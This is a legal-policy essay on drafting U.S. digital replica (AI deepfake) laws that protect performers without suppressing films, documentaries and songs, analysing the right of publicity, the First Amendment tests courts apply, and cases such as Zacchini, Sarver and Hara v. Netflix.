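# Drafting AI digital replica laws without suppressing expressive and documentary uses

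## What digital replica laws are and which speech they put at risk

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated copy of an identifiable person's voice or appearance, used in something the person did not perform or in a performance that someone has materially altered. Digital replica laws give the person depicted control over these copies and usually a right to sue anyone who publishes one without permission. That control can pass to heirs or to a company that buys it. Most of the laws in force are American state statutes from the past few years. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill, is the most far-reaching proposal.

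The term "digital replica" is older than the laws that use it. Makena Binker Cosen, a lawyer, traced its history for *Deepfakes* (2026), a symposium issue of the Columbia Journal of Law & the Arts. She found it first in writing about museums, where it meant a faithful digital copy of an artifact. Engineers then used it for models of machines, and by the late 2010s journalists were using it for computer-made doubles of actors. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, adopted the term, and legislatures followed. Many replicas harm nobody, such as the synthetic versions of their own voices that people can make with Apple's Personal Voice feature. The laws are about copies that the person never agreed to.

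### The right of publicity

Digital replica laws grew out of the right of publicity, the state-law right to control the use of one's name, image, likeness or voice. In the standard case, a company puts a famous athlete's face in a television commercial without her permission. She can sue, and a court can award damages and order the company to stop showing the commercial. The Congressional Research Service, in *Artificial Intelligence Prompts Renewed Consideration of a Federal Right of Publicity* (2024), cites a count of 35 states that recognized the right as of 2020. Sheffner (2026), in *From Merchandise to Movies*, finds a remedy in virtually every state, probably because he includes states that treat the claim as invasion of privacy.

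State laws vary widely. Some protect everyone, while others protect only people whose identity has commercial value. Some protect gestures and mannerisms as well as the face and voice, and courts have found defendants liable for using a driver's recognizable race car and a blonde robot that stood in for the game show host Vanna White. In some states the right ends at death, and in others the courts have not settled whether it does. Heirs keep the right for 20 years in Virginia, 70 in California, 100 in Oklahoma and possibly forever in Tennessee.

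The laws generally applied to advertising and merchandise. California's statute covers the use of a person's identity "on or in products, merchandise, or goods" or to advertise and sell them. New York's covers uses for advertising or "for the purposes of trade". Some states' laws go further and reach any use that commercially benefits the user, which can include a video game or comic book character based on a real person. But as a rule, the laws did not cover a film about someone.

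States that passed or amended publicity statutes in recent decades routinely exempted expressive works, meaning films, books, songs, television programs and similar works that are not advertisements for a product. California's statute on dead celebrities exempted plays, books, newspapers, musical compositions, audiovisual works and broadcasts, along with advertisements for any of them. Ohio, Arkansas, New York and Louisiana also have exemptions.

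An exemption matters most before anyone has sued, because a filmmaker can read it and know where the film stands. Without one, the filmmaker has to raise the First Amendment as a defense in each case. Sheffner gives the example of Porco, a convicted murderer who sued the Lifetime channel over a docudrama about him. The first court order barred the broadcast, but a higher court overturned it. In 2021, after eight years of litigation, a New York appeals court held that the First Amendment defeated the claim. Sheffner writes in his own name but is a lawyer at the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group. His alarm about the newer laws should be read with that in mind, though the length of the Porco litigation is a matter of record.

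### Commercial speech, expressive works and strict scrutiny

The old boundary follows the constitutional distinction between commercial speech and other speech. Commercial speech, in the Supreme Court's phrase, "does no more than propose a commercial transaction", and the First Amendment gives it less protection. A soft drink advertisement is commercial speech, but a feature film is not, even if a studio makes it purely for money.

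In 1915 the Supreme Court described the showing of films as "a business pure and simple" and declined to treat it as part of the press. It reversed that position in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952), after New York's education authorities withdrew the license of an Italian film, *The Miracle*, as "sacrilegious". The Court held that films are protected expression, reasoning that books, newspapers and magazines are also sold for profit and keep their protection. It added that the Constitution does not require absolute freedom to show every film at all times and places. Legislatures therefore keep some power over films, but they need a much better reason to restrict a film than to restrict a billboard.

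How strictly a court reviews a digital replica law depends on whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of the topic discussed or the message expressed. The leading modern case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), concerned a town's rules for signs. Gilbert, Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet with no time limit, but it limited signs directing people to an event to six square feet and allowed them only from 12 hours before the event until an hour after. A small church with no building, which put out signs each weekend to say where it was meeting, sued. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the church. It held that the sign code was content-based on its face and so had to pass strict scrutiny, even if the town's motive was innocent. Strict scrutiny requires the government to prove that a law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored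 to it.

That reasoning matters for replica laws in two ways. First, a law can fail because it leaves out much of the harm it names, as well as because it restricts too much speech. Gilbert lost on tailoring because it could hardly claim that strict limits on the church's signs were necessary for the look of the town while its code let other signs create the same problem. Second, Gilbert's code was content-based because of the distinctions it drew among the 23 categories of sign it exempted from its permit rule. A clause that spares parody or news also sorts speech by what it expresses. Such clauses help a replica law on tailoring by narrowing it, but they do not free it from strict scrutiny.

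Courts have applied strict scrutiny to publicity claims over films. Jeffrey Sarver, an Army sergeant, claimed that *The Hurt Locker* used his identity without permission. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that California's right of publicity, if it applied to the film, would be "simply a content-based speech restriction", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Finds First Amendment Protects Against Right-of-Publicity Claim* (2017). Sarver lost because he could show no compelling interest in preventing the film. *Ninth Circuit Tosses Hurt Locker Case* (2016), by the legal scholar Jennifer Rothman, called the outcome "absolutely correct" but found the court's explanation of why the makers of two sports video games had recently lost on the same defense unconvincing. Strict scrutiny is thus one of several tests that judges use when publicity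 rights conflict with free speech, but it is the one a drafter should plan for.

Courts could still uphold some replica laws. Sheffner concedes that a court could find a compelling interest in protecting the livelihoods of living actors and singers from unauthorized copies that replace them.

### The three harms behind the new laws

Sexual deepfakes came first, in late 2017, when videos began to spread online that put the faces of actresses and singers, including Gal Gadot and Taylor Swift, onto the bodies of pornographic performers. More legislatures have responded to this harm than to any other caused by digital replicas. By September 2025, at least 45 states had laws against such material. In May 2025, President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fabricated, without consent and requires platforms to remove them within 48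 hours of a notice.

Election deepfakes particularly worry politicians. In the best-known case, New Hampshire voters received phone calls in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. Twenty states had election deepfake laws by the end of 2024, and two of those banned the deepfakes even when they were labeled as not authentic.

The remaining harm, the replacement of performers, is the reason the law now reaches films and songs. As early as 1987, a short film shown at a Canadian engineering convention starred synthetic versions of Marilyn Monroe and Humphrey Bogart. In the early 2020s, it became possible for an anonymous person with ordinary equipment to make convincing replicas.

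On Saturday, April 15, 2023, a TikTok user called Ghostwriter977 posted "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals imitating Drake and the Weeknd. NCC News reported in *Music industry reacts to AI generated vocals that mimic Drake the Weeknd* that by Monday it had more than 15 million views across several TikTok videos and over 600,000 streams on Spotify. Spotify removed it that day. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Fake AI-generated Drake/the Weeknd song pulled from streaming services* (2023) that Universal Music Group, both singers' label, called the song a breach of copyright and asked whether streaming services wanted to be on the side of artists or "on the side of deep fakes, fraud and denying artists their due compensation".

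The copyright claim was weaker than it sounded, because copyright protects recordings and compositions but does not forbid imitating a voice. YouTube took the song down, but according to the Congressional Research Service, the alleged infringement was an unauthorized sample of another recording, not the imitation of Drake. The right of publicity was not a sure remedy either. States differ on whether it covers imitations of a voice or only the actual voice, and the song was not being used to sell another product.

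### From merchandise into films and songs

New York passed the first digital replica law in 2020. It created a right against digital replicas of dead performers in live musical performances and in scripted films and shows where the replica plays a fictional character. The right applied only if the public was likely to think the performer's heirs had approved the replica, which made it closer to a rule against consumer fraud than to a property right. Louisiana passed a narrow law protecting living performers in 2022.

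In 2024 legislators introduced broad replica bills in at least ten states, and California, Tennessee and Illinois enacted theirs. California's amendment removed part of the old exemption, so the state's law now covers a dead person's replica in an "expressive audiovisual work or sound recording", with exceptions for uses such as satire, criticism and biographical drama. In 2025 Montana followed Tennessee's model, and New York's legislature dropped the deception requirement from the state's 2020 replica right. According to WashU Law's *Regulating AI and Digital Replicas in Publicity Rights*, California's change took effect on January 1, 2025 and Montana's law a year later. About a dozen other states considered similar bills in 2024 and 2025 but did not pass them.

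The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), S. 4591, would create a national property right in one's voice and visual likeness. With listed exceptions, it would impose liability for making an unauthorized replica available to the public in any kind of work. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). It has not become law, and Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

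The Motion Picture Association and SAG-AFTRA both endorsed the 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act, as did the record labels, Google and OpenAI, so this is not simply a fight between performers and studios. The studios are worried about how the laws are worded, and for now people can judge the laws only by their wording. When Sheffner wrote, he knew of no lawsuit under the replica provisions of any of the five state laws he discussed.

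### Overbreadth and underprotection

A digital replica law is overbroad if it reaches a substantial amount of protected speech along with the harm it targets. Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes a person liable for knowingly making an individual's voice or likeness available to the public without authorization. That clause doesn't mention computers, so its wording covers a documentary that plays a genuine interview with a dead singer as well as a cloned song. The statute has exemptions, but they now apply only "to the extent" that the First Amendment protects the use. The filmmaker therefore has to win the constitutional argument to use an exemption that was meant to make that argument unnecessary.

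The opposite error is underprotection, where a replica harms someone who has no usable legal remedy. Louisiana's provision for living people covers professional performers when a replica in a scripted audiovisual work or live dramatic performance gives the clear impression that the performer is playing a fictional character. "Heart on My Sleeve" would fall outside it, because a streamed song is neither kind of work. So would a fake recording of a schoolteacher, who is not a professional performer.

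Fixing one error tends to cause the other, so the order of the drafter's decisions matters. The first decision is which harm the law addresses, because strict scrutiny begins with the interest the state means to protect, and a law against sexual deepfakes needs different plaintiffs and far fewer exceptions than a law about cloned singers. The second is the definition, which settles what counts as a replica and which acts involving one create liability. Exceptions come third, to exempt protected works that even a careful definition covers. Relying on them to fix a loose definition leads to the problems in Tennessee's law.

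The fourth decision is how to enforce the law. Much of the material is on platforms, and a federal statute, Section 230, shields them from most liability for what their users post. A removal procedure strong enough to help a victim can also take down a lawful film before a judge has considered the exceptions. Finally, the drafter tests the text on concrete cases, such as a docudrama about a murderer or a hit song that uses replicas of the voices of singers who never sang it, and revises whichever earlier decision produced the wrong result.

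## The tests courts use when publicity rights meet free speech

A defendant can argue that the First Amendment protects a work even if none of the exceptions in a replica law cover it. Judges have no agreed way to decide that argument. They use at least five tests, and the same use of the same person can be lawful under one and unlawful under another. Bigman, in *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, calls publicity law "a notoriously messy area" and asks how courts will apply it to AI replicas. Drafters need to know the tests because filmmakers not protected by an exception have to rely on them.

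### Zacchini and the line the Supreme Court left undrawn

The disagreement goes back to *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the only right of publicity case the U.S. Supreme Court has decided. In 1972, Hugo Zacchini performed a human cannonball act at a county fair in Burton, Ohio, flying from a cannon into a net some 200 feet away in about 15 seconds. He asked a freelance reporter not to film it. The reporter complied that day, but a television producer sent him back the next day to record the whole flight, and the station showed it on the eleven o'clock news with friendly commentary. Zacchini sued for damages. Ohio's supreme court ruled for the station, holding that the First Amendment let it report matters of public interest.

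The U.S. Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four, holding that the Constitution does not shield the media "when they broadcast a performer's entire act without his consent". Its reasons were mostly economic. People who can watch an act free on television are less willing to pay to see it, so the broadcast was like stopping Zacchini from charging admission. (The fair did not charge separately for his act.) The Court added that payment encourages performers to create new acts, much as copyright encourages authors. It also stressed that Zacchini wanted money and had not tried to stop the broadcast.

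Performers' advocates draw on this reasoning. Curren's 2023 Texas Law Review note, *Digital Replicas*, argues that it supports extending publicity rights to replicas in films, because the Court recognized that a performance has economic value worth protecting. The argument has some force, since the Court called Zacchini's claim perhaps the strongest case for a right of publicity. The station had taken the activity that made his reputation, and a replica that sings in a singer's voice comes close to doing the same.

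But the Court's decision was narrow. It said the case would have been very different if the station had merely reported on the act, with or without Zacchini's picture. In a footnote, it added that Zacchini was not trying to stop the station "from staging or filming its own 'human cannonball' act". *Zacchini* does not settle how to treat a film with a digital replica, in which the filmmaker stages a new performance, as the station remained free to do, but with a copy of the performer.

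Justice Powell, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the "entire act" formula was too vague even when applied to a human cannonball act. He noted that the act had probably included several minutes of fanfare before the shot, so the 15-second clip may not have shown all of it. He would have asked what the station did with the film. He predicted that under the majority's rule, a news editor unsure whether footage showed an entire act would drop it, and filmmakers now have the same worry about replica laws.

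The Court also said that Ohio could protect the press in such cases under its own law. The First Amendment sets a minimum, so a legislature can exempt more speech than the courts require.

The incentive argument has weakened with time. *Privacy, Property, and Publicity* (Lemley, 2019) reviews a book in which Jennifer Rothman identifies *Zacchini* as the case that established the right of publicity as a form of intellectual property. Lemley and Rothman both doubt that people need a publicity right to motivate them to become famous. That doubt is weaker for replicas that replace paid work, since a session singer who loses bookings to a copy of her voice may well stop singing for a living.

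### Transformative use

The most influential of the lower courts' tests comes from the California Supreme Court. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), the company that owned the Three Stooges' publicity rights sued Saderup, an artist who sold lithographs and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the comedians. The court adapted an idea from copyright law and asked whether the celebrity's likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance of the work in question". In a close case, a judge can also ask whether the work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. If it comes mainly from the artist's creativity, skill and reputation, the judge presumes that the First Amendment protects the work. Saderup lost because the court found that he had used his skill to make conventional portraits that exploited the Stooges' fame.

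The same court ruled for the publisher in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter had sued over a comic book whose villains, the Autumn brothers, were half human and half worm. One of them wore a tall black hat like Johnny's. The court reasoned that the brothers were cartoon characters in a larger story, and that a fan who wanted pictures of the Winters would not accept these drawings as a substitute.

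Open fantasy does well under this test. Weisbord (2016), in *A Copyright Right of Publicity*, gives the example of the figure skater Brian Boitano, who appears in the *South Park* film as a superhuman rescuer while children sing "What Would Brian Boitano Do?" Nobody asked his permission, and Weisbord concludes that the filmmakers probably had no legal duty to do so. (Boitano liked the song and later used its title on merchandise for his charity.)

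Video game companies have fared worse in court. In *No Doubt v. Activision* (2011), the members of a rock band had licensed their likenesses for the game *Band Hero*, then discovered that players could make the band's avatars perform other artists' songs. A California appeals court ruled for the band because the avatars were exact depictions of the musicians performing rock music, the activity that had made them famous. The court held that the game's fantasy settings and other creative elements did not change that.

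In 2013, two federal appeals courts ruled for college quarterbacks who had sued Electronic Arts over its football games. The games left out players' names but reproduced details such as height, weight and jersey number. In *Hart v. Electronic Arts*, the Third Circuit compared the rival tests and chose transformative use. It ruled for Ryan Hart even though people playing the game could change his avatar's appearance. In *Keller v. Electronic Arts*, the Ninth Circuit applied the same test to Sam Keller's claim. Each court split two to one, and both dissenting judges objected that the majority had examined the avatar and ignored the rest of the game.

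### Predominant use

Missouri's supreme court rejected the transformative test in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). The case concerned the comic book *Spawn*, which included a violent mafia boss called Tony Twistelli. The comic's creator, Todd McFarlane, acknowledged that he had borrowed the name from Tony Twist, a professional hockey player known for fighting. The character did not look like Twist or play hockey.

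Under the Missouri test, a court asks which purpose predominates. If a product mainly exploits the commercial value of someone's identity, the person can sue even if the product has some expressive content. If it mainly makes an expressive comment on the person, the speech gets more weight. The court found that McFarlane had used Twist's name mainly to sell comics, partly because he had marketed *Spawn* to hockey fans. After a new trial, a jury awarded Twist $15 million. Twist would probably have lost under California's test, because a mafia boss who shares only a name and a tough reputation with a hockey player is at least as transformed as the Winters were.

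The predominant use test requires judges to estimate how much of a creative work is art and how much is commerce. The Third Circuit refused to adopt it in *Hart* for that reason, saying in effect that judges should not be art critics. The estimate is especially hard for films, because a studio that puts a well-known singer in a drama usually does so both to make the scene good and to sell tickets.

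### Relatedness

The test most generous to speakers comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* was about two Italian cabaret performers who used to imitate Ginger Rogers and Fred Astaire, and Rogers sued under trademark law and the right of publicity. On the publicity claim, the Second Circuit held that a film's title may use a celebrity's name unless it is wholly unrelated to the film or is a disguised advertisement for something else. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), an influential summary of state law, similarly treats fiction, news, entertainment and the advertising for them as generally outside the right. But a person may have a claim if someone uses her identity solely to attract attention to an unrelated work.

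A screenwriter can apply the *Rogers* test while writing, which is a large advantage, but the test gives performers little protection. A producer who clones a singer for a film about that singer will always pass, even if the replica replaces work the singer would have been paid for. *Hart* and *Keller* both rejected the test for publicity claims, mainly because it was designed to address consumer confusion, while the right of publicity protects the value of a person's identity whether or not anyone is confused.

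The choice of test can decide a case. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit ruled against Electronic Arts in *Keller* and, on the same day, ruled for the company in a suit by the football star Jim Brown, whose likeness appeared in its *Madden NFL* games. Brown claimed false endorsement under federal trademark law, where the Ninth Circuit follows *Rogers*. Under the *Rogers* trademark test, the use is lawful unless it has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content.

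The Supreme Court narrowed the *Rogers* test for trademark cases in *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), which involved a "Bad Spaniels" dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle. The Court held that the test does not apply when a company uses a trademark to identify the source of its own goods. It did not decide whether the test is valid in other cases.

In *Hara v. Netflix* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied that decision to a person's likeness. Lance Hara, who performs in drag as Vicky Vox, sued over a ten-second scene in the animated series *Q-Force*. In the scene, a silent drag queen with Vox's hair, makeup and figure snaps open a fan in a West Hollywood bar. Netflix also used the moment in a teaser. The court held that *Rogers* still applied because nothing in the scene or the teaser suggested that Vox was the source of the show. Her trademark claim failed because the scene had artistic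 relevance and contained no explicit misstatement.

None of this formally changes publicity law, but in practice publicity and trademark law may be merging. Tushnet (2026), a law professor who had predicted this, describes a ruling against the company Pixels in which the court rejected both the *Rogers* and transformative use defenses because it considered Pixels to be making trademark use of the material. That reasoning could matter to a company that sells a virtual performer under a real singer's name, though it would not threaten a drama that uses a replica in one scene.

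### Case-by-case balancing

Some courts weigh the publicity right directly against the interest in free speech. *Cardtoons v. Major League Baseball Players Association* (1996) concerned trading cards that mocked baseball players, including one that showed Barry Bonds as "Treasury Bonds". The Tenth Circuit found that the cards violated Oklahoma's publicity statute, but it ruled for the card company after examining the reasons for having such a right. It concluded that players would still have ample incentive to play baseball if the cards were allowed, and that they were unlikely to license jokes about themselves, so enforcing the right would mostly suppress the jokes.

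The Eighth Circuit reasoned similarly in *C.B.C. Distribution v. Major League Baseball Advanced Media* (2007). A fantasy baseball company used players' names and statistics without a license. The court held that this violated the right of publicity in Missouri, whose supreme court had ruled for Twist, but that the First Amendment prevailed. It noted that the information was already public and that the players earned large sums from playing and from endorsements.

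Both results look right, but they depend heavily on who the plaintiffs were. A rich athlete loses almost nothing to a parody card, but a voice actor may lose most of her income to a cheap copy, and a judge weighing the same interests could easily rule for her. Balancing is therefore fair to the parties in court but a poor guide for everyone else. Ramsey (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, made this objection to an earlier federal bill, the No AI FRAUD Act, which would have required courts to balance the public interest in a use against the property interest in a voice or likeness. She told the senators that nobody could predict which uses were lawful until a court ruled, and that some defendants would settle because they could not afford to litigate.

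### Strict scrutiny and the docudrama rulings

In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), the *Hurt Locker* case, the Ninth Circuit found no compelling state interest, for a reason that is important for replicas. Sergeant Sarver was a private person who had done his job and had not built up a marketable performance or identity, so California had no interest in giving him an economic incentive to live the life he would have lived anyway. The court distinguished *Zacchini* and *Keller* on that basis.

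A singer, by contrast, has invested in a performance and an identity, and a replica may take the value of both. *Sarver* is therefore strong authority for protecting a film about a soldier, a politician or a crime victim, but much weaker authority for protecting one in which a replica replaces a living performer. The filmmaker could still win under strict scrutiny, but the state would have an interest it lacked in *Sarver*.

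Strict scrutiny also differs from the other four tests because the judge examines the law as well as the work and the person in it, including whether the law restricts more speech than it needs to. It is therefore the only one of the five tests whose outcome a drafter can directly influence by writing a narrower statute.

California and New York courts have both protected docudramas, though at very different speeds. Olivia de Havilland sued the FX channel in 2017 over the miniseries *Feud*, in which Catherine Zeta-Jones played her, objecting that FX had not asked her permission and had shown her as a gossip. The trial judge let the case proceed. Nine months after she sued, the California Court of Appeal reversed that decision and ended the case in *De Havilland v. FX Networks* (2018). The court said that filmmakers do not need permission to portray real people. It doubted that the transformative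 test suited films, but found that *Feud* passed because the de Havilland character was on screen for under 17 of the series' 392 minutes and the series owed its value mainly to its writers and actors.

*Porco v. Lifetime*, the eight-year New York case, continued long after the film had aired. In 2017 an appeals court let it proceed because Porco alleged that the filmmakers had largely invented their account. The court did not accept until 2021 that the film was a broadly accurate dramatization and that the filmmakers had told viewers so. Much of the difference from *De Havilland* was procedural. California's anti-SLAPP statute lets a defendant ask a court to dismiss a weak claim against speech early, and appeal at once if the judge refuses.

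An actor played the real person in all of these works, and viewers of *Feud* knew they were not watching de Havilland herself. A court that protects a docudrama because viewers know it is a dramatization has not decided how to treat a work in which the face and voice seem to be the person's own.

### The realism difficulty

A replica is realistic by definition. New York's statute, as Curren quotes it, covers a computer-made performance "so realistic that a reasonable observer would believe it is a performance" by the person portrayed. A cartoon or a half-worm character does not meet that definition. The visible changes that won the case for DC Comics would take a work outside a replica law, so the defendant would not need a constitutional defense. Every work the law still covers contains an unaltered likeness. If a judge looks for transformation in the likeness itself, every defendant loses,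 including the makers of a serious historical film.

Realism is often the reason for using a replica. A director who recreates a lost concert or an unrecorded conversation wants the person to look and sound right. That accuracy is a merit of the work, but a judge who rewards alteration counts it against the defense. Curren considers the test's tendency to favor actors an advantage, which is reasonable when the replica is a cheap substitute for hiring the actor but much less so when it is one witness in a film about a war.

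The outcome then depends on whether the court looks at the likeness or the whole work. The phrase "raw materials" in *Comedy III* suggests the whole work, since raw materials are used to make something else. *Winter* relied on both the larger story and the brothers' strange appearance. In *No Doubt*, *Hart* and *Keller*, the courts focused on the avatars. The two dissenters in the football cases, *Hart* and *Keller*, objected that this turned the test into a comparison of faces.

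The best recent evidence comes from Vox's second lawsuit. After the federal courts dismissed her trademark claim, she brought her publicity claims in state court, where the trial judge refused to strike them because he thought her likeness served no expressive purpose in the show. Three judges of the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Hara v. Netflix* (2026). They accepted that the cartoon resembled Vox and had no fantastical features to set it apart from her, but found that her likeness "was transformed into part of a greater creative product" because she was a small part of a larger story and helped make the bar feel real. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, called the decision correct.

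The opinion is of limited help to filmmakers. The court did not certify it for publication, so under California's rules parties generally cannot cite it as precedent. The character was also a cartoon, which no viewer would mistake for Vox herself. The court distinguished *No Doubt* and *Keller* because those defendants had shown people doing what made them famous. Vox is famous for her band and the events she hosts, but *Q-Force* showed her sitting in a bar and did not copy one of her acts or offer a substitute for one.

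That distinction is awkward for biographical films about musicians, which will include performances. A judge could read *Hara* as protecting a singer's replica in a scene where she argues with her manager and *No Doubt* as denying it protection in a scene where she performs on stage. Neither court had to consider such a film. The California Court of Appeal did repeat in *Hara* that "transformative" is not the ideal word for judging films and television, though it found the underlying principles easy enough to apply to a ten-second cartoon.

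The dispute over ten seconds of a cartoon drag queen with a fan lasted nearly three years, from Vox's first suit in May 2023 to the state court's ruling in March 2026. Netflix needed rulings from two appellate courts to establish that it could show the footage.

### One scene under all five tests

Suppose a studio makes a feature film about the collapse of a record company. In one six-minute scene, a replica of a living singer, used without her consent, performs one of her hits at the company's last concert and then quarrels with the company's owner backstage. The replica is indistinguishable from real footage. The studio has licensed the song and kept her out of the trailer and posters. The outcomes below are predictions, since no court has decided such a case.

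| Test | Question for the court | The singer's scene | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | Is her likeness raw material for an original work, or the work's sum and substance? | She has a small part in a long film, but the replica looks exactly like her and does what made her famous. | The studio wins if the judge looks at the whole film, as in *Hara*. The singer can win if the judge looks at the replica, as in *No Doubt*. |
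| Predominant use | Does the work mainly exploit the commercial value of her identity? | Most of the film concerns other people, and the studio did not use her to sell it. | The studio probably wins. A trailer built around her would hurt its case. |
| Relatedness | Is she wholly unrelated to the work, or is the work a disguised advertisement? | She recorded for the company, so she belongs in the story. | The studio wins. |
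| Balancing | Does the value of the speech outweigh the harm to her? | She loses a fee and control over her performance, and viewers may think she took part. The film tells a true story that she cannot veto if an actor plays her. | Uncertain. |
| Strict scrutiny | Does the law serve a compelling interest, and is it narrowly tailored? | The state has a better interest than in *Sarver*, but one scene does little to replace her as a performer. | The studio probably wins against a broad law. Against a law limited to replicas that replace performers, the result is uncertain. |

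Changing the facts affects each test differently. If the film were a 90-minute concert in which the replica sang 20 songs, the studio would probably lose under both transformative use and predominant use. It would also have a harder time under strict scrutiny, because a full concert most resembles the broadcast of Zacchini's entire act. The concert would still pass the relatedness test, because the songs are the singer's own. If the replica instead played a fictional detective, relatedness would become one of the singer's better arguments, because the story would have nothing to do with her.

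The 90-minute concert differs from the six-minute scene because people might watch the concert instead of paying to see the singer. Judges have considered this kind of substitution under several different tests. It was the main economic concern in *Zacchini*, and it helped defeat Vox's claim in *Hara*. In *Winter*, it came up when the court asked what the musicians' fans would accept. Ramsey suggested to the Senate that a replica law include a flexible defense that lets courts consider whether the replica could substitute for the person's actual performance. Realism alone does not make a replica a substitute, because even a perfect replica in a short historical scene replaces very little. A rough one used in an endless stream of new songs could replace a good deal.

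### Rulings on AI tools

Courts have so far applied these tests to AI products only at early stages of litigation. The leading example is a suit over Reface, a smartphone app that swaps users' faces into clips of celebrities. Kyland Young, a cast member of the reality show *Big Brother*, found that its searchable catalog included clips of him. According to the trial court's order, available as FindLaw's *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, free users got a clip with the watermark "made with reface app" and could pay $5.99 for a week or $36.99 for life to remove it. Young claimed that the free clips advertised the paid version and that the company was using his identity to sell subscriptions.

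In *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc*, the trial judge treated the app's users rather than the company as the speakers, but accepted that the app gave them a tool for expression. That brought the case within the anti-SLAPP statute, though Young's claim could still go forward. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2024. NeoCortext could have won on transformative use at that stage only if no reasonable judge or jury could find the clips untransformed. The court relied on *Keller* and on Young's allegation that the clips showed him in the role he was known for.

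The ruling shows how demanding the test can be. Reface replaces the celebrity's face with the user's, which is about as large a change as anyone can make to a likeness, yet that was not enough for an early win. *Young* is still weak authority about films because it is unpublished, decided only that the claim could continue, and concerned advertising for an app.

NeoCortext also tried on appeal to raise a separate First Amendment defense of the kind that succeeded in *Sarver*. In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit refused to consider it because the company had not properly raised it in the district court, explaining that transformative use under California law is "a separate defense and a distinct analysis". A filmmaker sued in California should therefore plead both defenses from the start.

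New York's courts have faced the same technology with less discussion of free speech. As Sheffner notes, the state's highest court held in 2018 that a digital avatar may count as a "portrait" under the old publicity statute. In 2025 a federal judge in New York considered a suit by two voice actors who accused the company Lovo of cloning their voices and selling the clones. Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) reports that the judge let their publicity claims proceed but dismissed their copyright claims over the newly generated speech. Lovo's main argument against the publicity claims concerned the wording of New York's statutes, so the ruling offers little guidance on how a court would weigh a film or a song. The judge acknowledged that the case raised difficult questions, "some of first impression", as quoted by LexBlog.

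A federal court has already used strict scrutiny against a law on AI-made media, one of California's election deepfake laws. In entertainment, the closest thing to a test case involved the comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008. In January 2024 two podcasters released an hour-long comedy special in an imitation of his voice, and his estate sued. The special was a full-length performance by a copy of a famous performer, but the defendants could have defended it as a new creative work, so a judge would have had to choose among the tests. The parties settled within months, before any court ruled on that defense.

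## Choosing the harms and the people the law protects

A replica law with a vague purpose is very hard to defend under strict scrutiny because a judge cannot tell which of its restrictions serve the state's claimed interest.

The substitute text of S. 4591 that U.S. Senators Coons and Blackburn prepared does not state what harm it is meant to prevent. The closest it comes to a statement of purpose is its long title, "To protect intellectual property rights in the voice and visual likeness of individuals", which names only a type of right. Congress cannot justify a new property right by the need to protect that same right, so government lawyers would have to identify the harm later, in court.

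Ramsey raised this problem in her 2024 testimony on an earlier draft of the NO FAKES Act. The draft's single claim covered deceptive impersonation, sexual deepfakes, lost work for performers and unpaid use of a person's identity, and she thought it too broad for any of them. She recommended a separate claim for each harm, with its own requirements and defenses. One of her examples was the draft's rule that a disclaimer is no defense. The rule makes sense for sexual deepfakes, which humiliate the victim even when labeled, but much less sense in a law against deception, because a clear label may prevent the deception. S. 4591 still covers all these harms with a single right, and it keeps the disclaimer rule.

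In *The First Amendment and the Right(s) of Publicity* (2020), the law professors Post and Rothman argue that publicity law is confused because it forbids using someone's identity without specifying the injury. Other torts have elements that fit a particular harm. For example, the same insult can be defamation if it damages a reputation, or intentional infliction of emotional distress if the speaker meant to hurt someone. Post and Rothman identify four interests behind publicity suits: the value of a performance, the commercial value of an identity, a person's control over how others use that identity, and dignity.

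They also divide speech into three kinds: commercial speech; public discourse, which includes films, books, songs, news and most social media; and commodities, such as a plastic bust of a famous person. Courts often treat commodities as raising no free speech issue. Publicity law already covers advertising and merchandise, so the important question about each interest is whether it can justify restricting public discourse.

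Post and Rothman do not expect courts to apply *Reed* literally to publicity claims. They think doing so might eliminate the right, except possibly for claims about confusion, and that judges will not go that far with such a well-established tort. Relying on that prediction would be risky for a drafter, since Ramsey and Sheffner both expect strict scrutiny for laws that reach films.

### Lost work for performers

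The best reason for extending the law to films and songs is that a replica can take a performer's job. Post and Rothman base their "right of performance" on *Zacchini*, the human cannonball case. The right protects a particular performance, as copyright protects a particular book, and does not depend on fame. It would cover someone who teaches hairstyles on YouTube but not someone filmed in the street by a stranger, who did not set out to perform. Courts enforce copyright even against news magazines without heightened scrutiny, partly because copyright has internal limits such as fair use. A right of performance would need similar limits.

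A right of performance that covers only recorded performances is narrower than most performers would want. If a studio digitally reworked Tom Cruise's recorded performance in *Top Gun* to make a sequel without him, it could violate that right. Hiring an actor to imitate him would not, and neither would creating a new digital performance without captured footage. In those cases, Cruise would have to rely on the commercial value of his identity, which is a much weaker ground for restricting a film.

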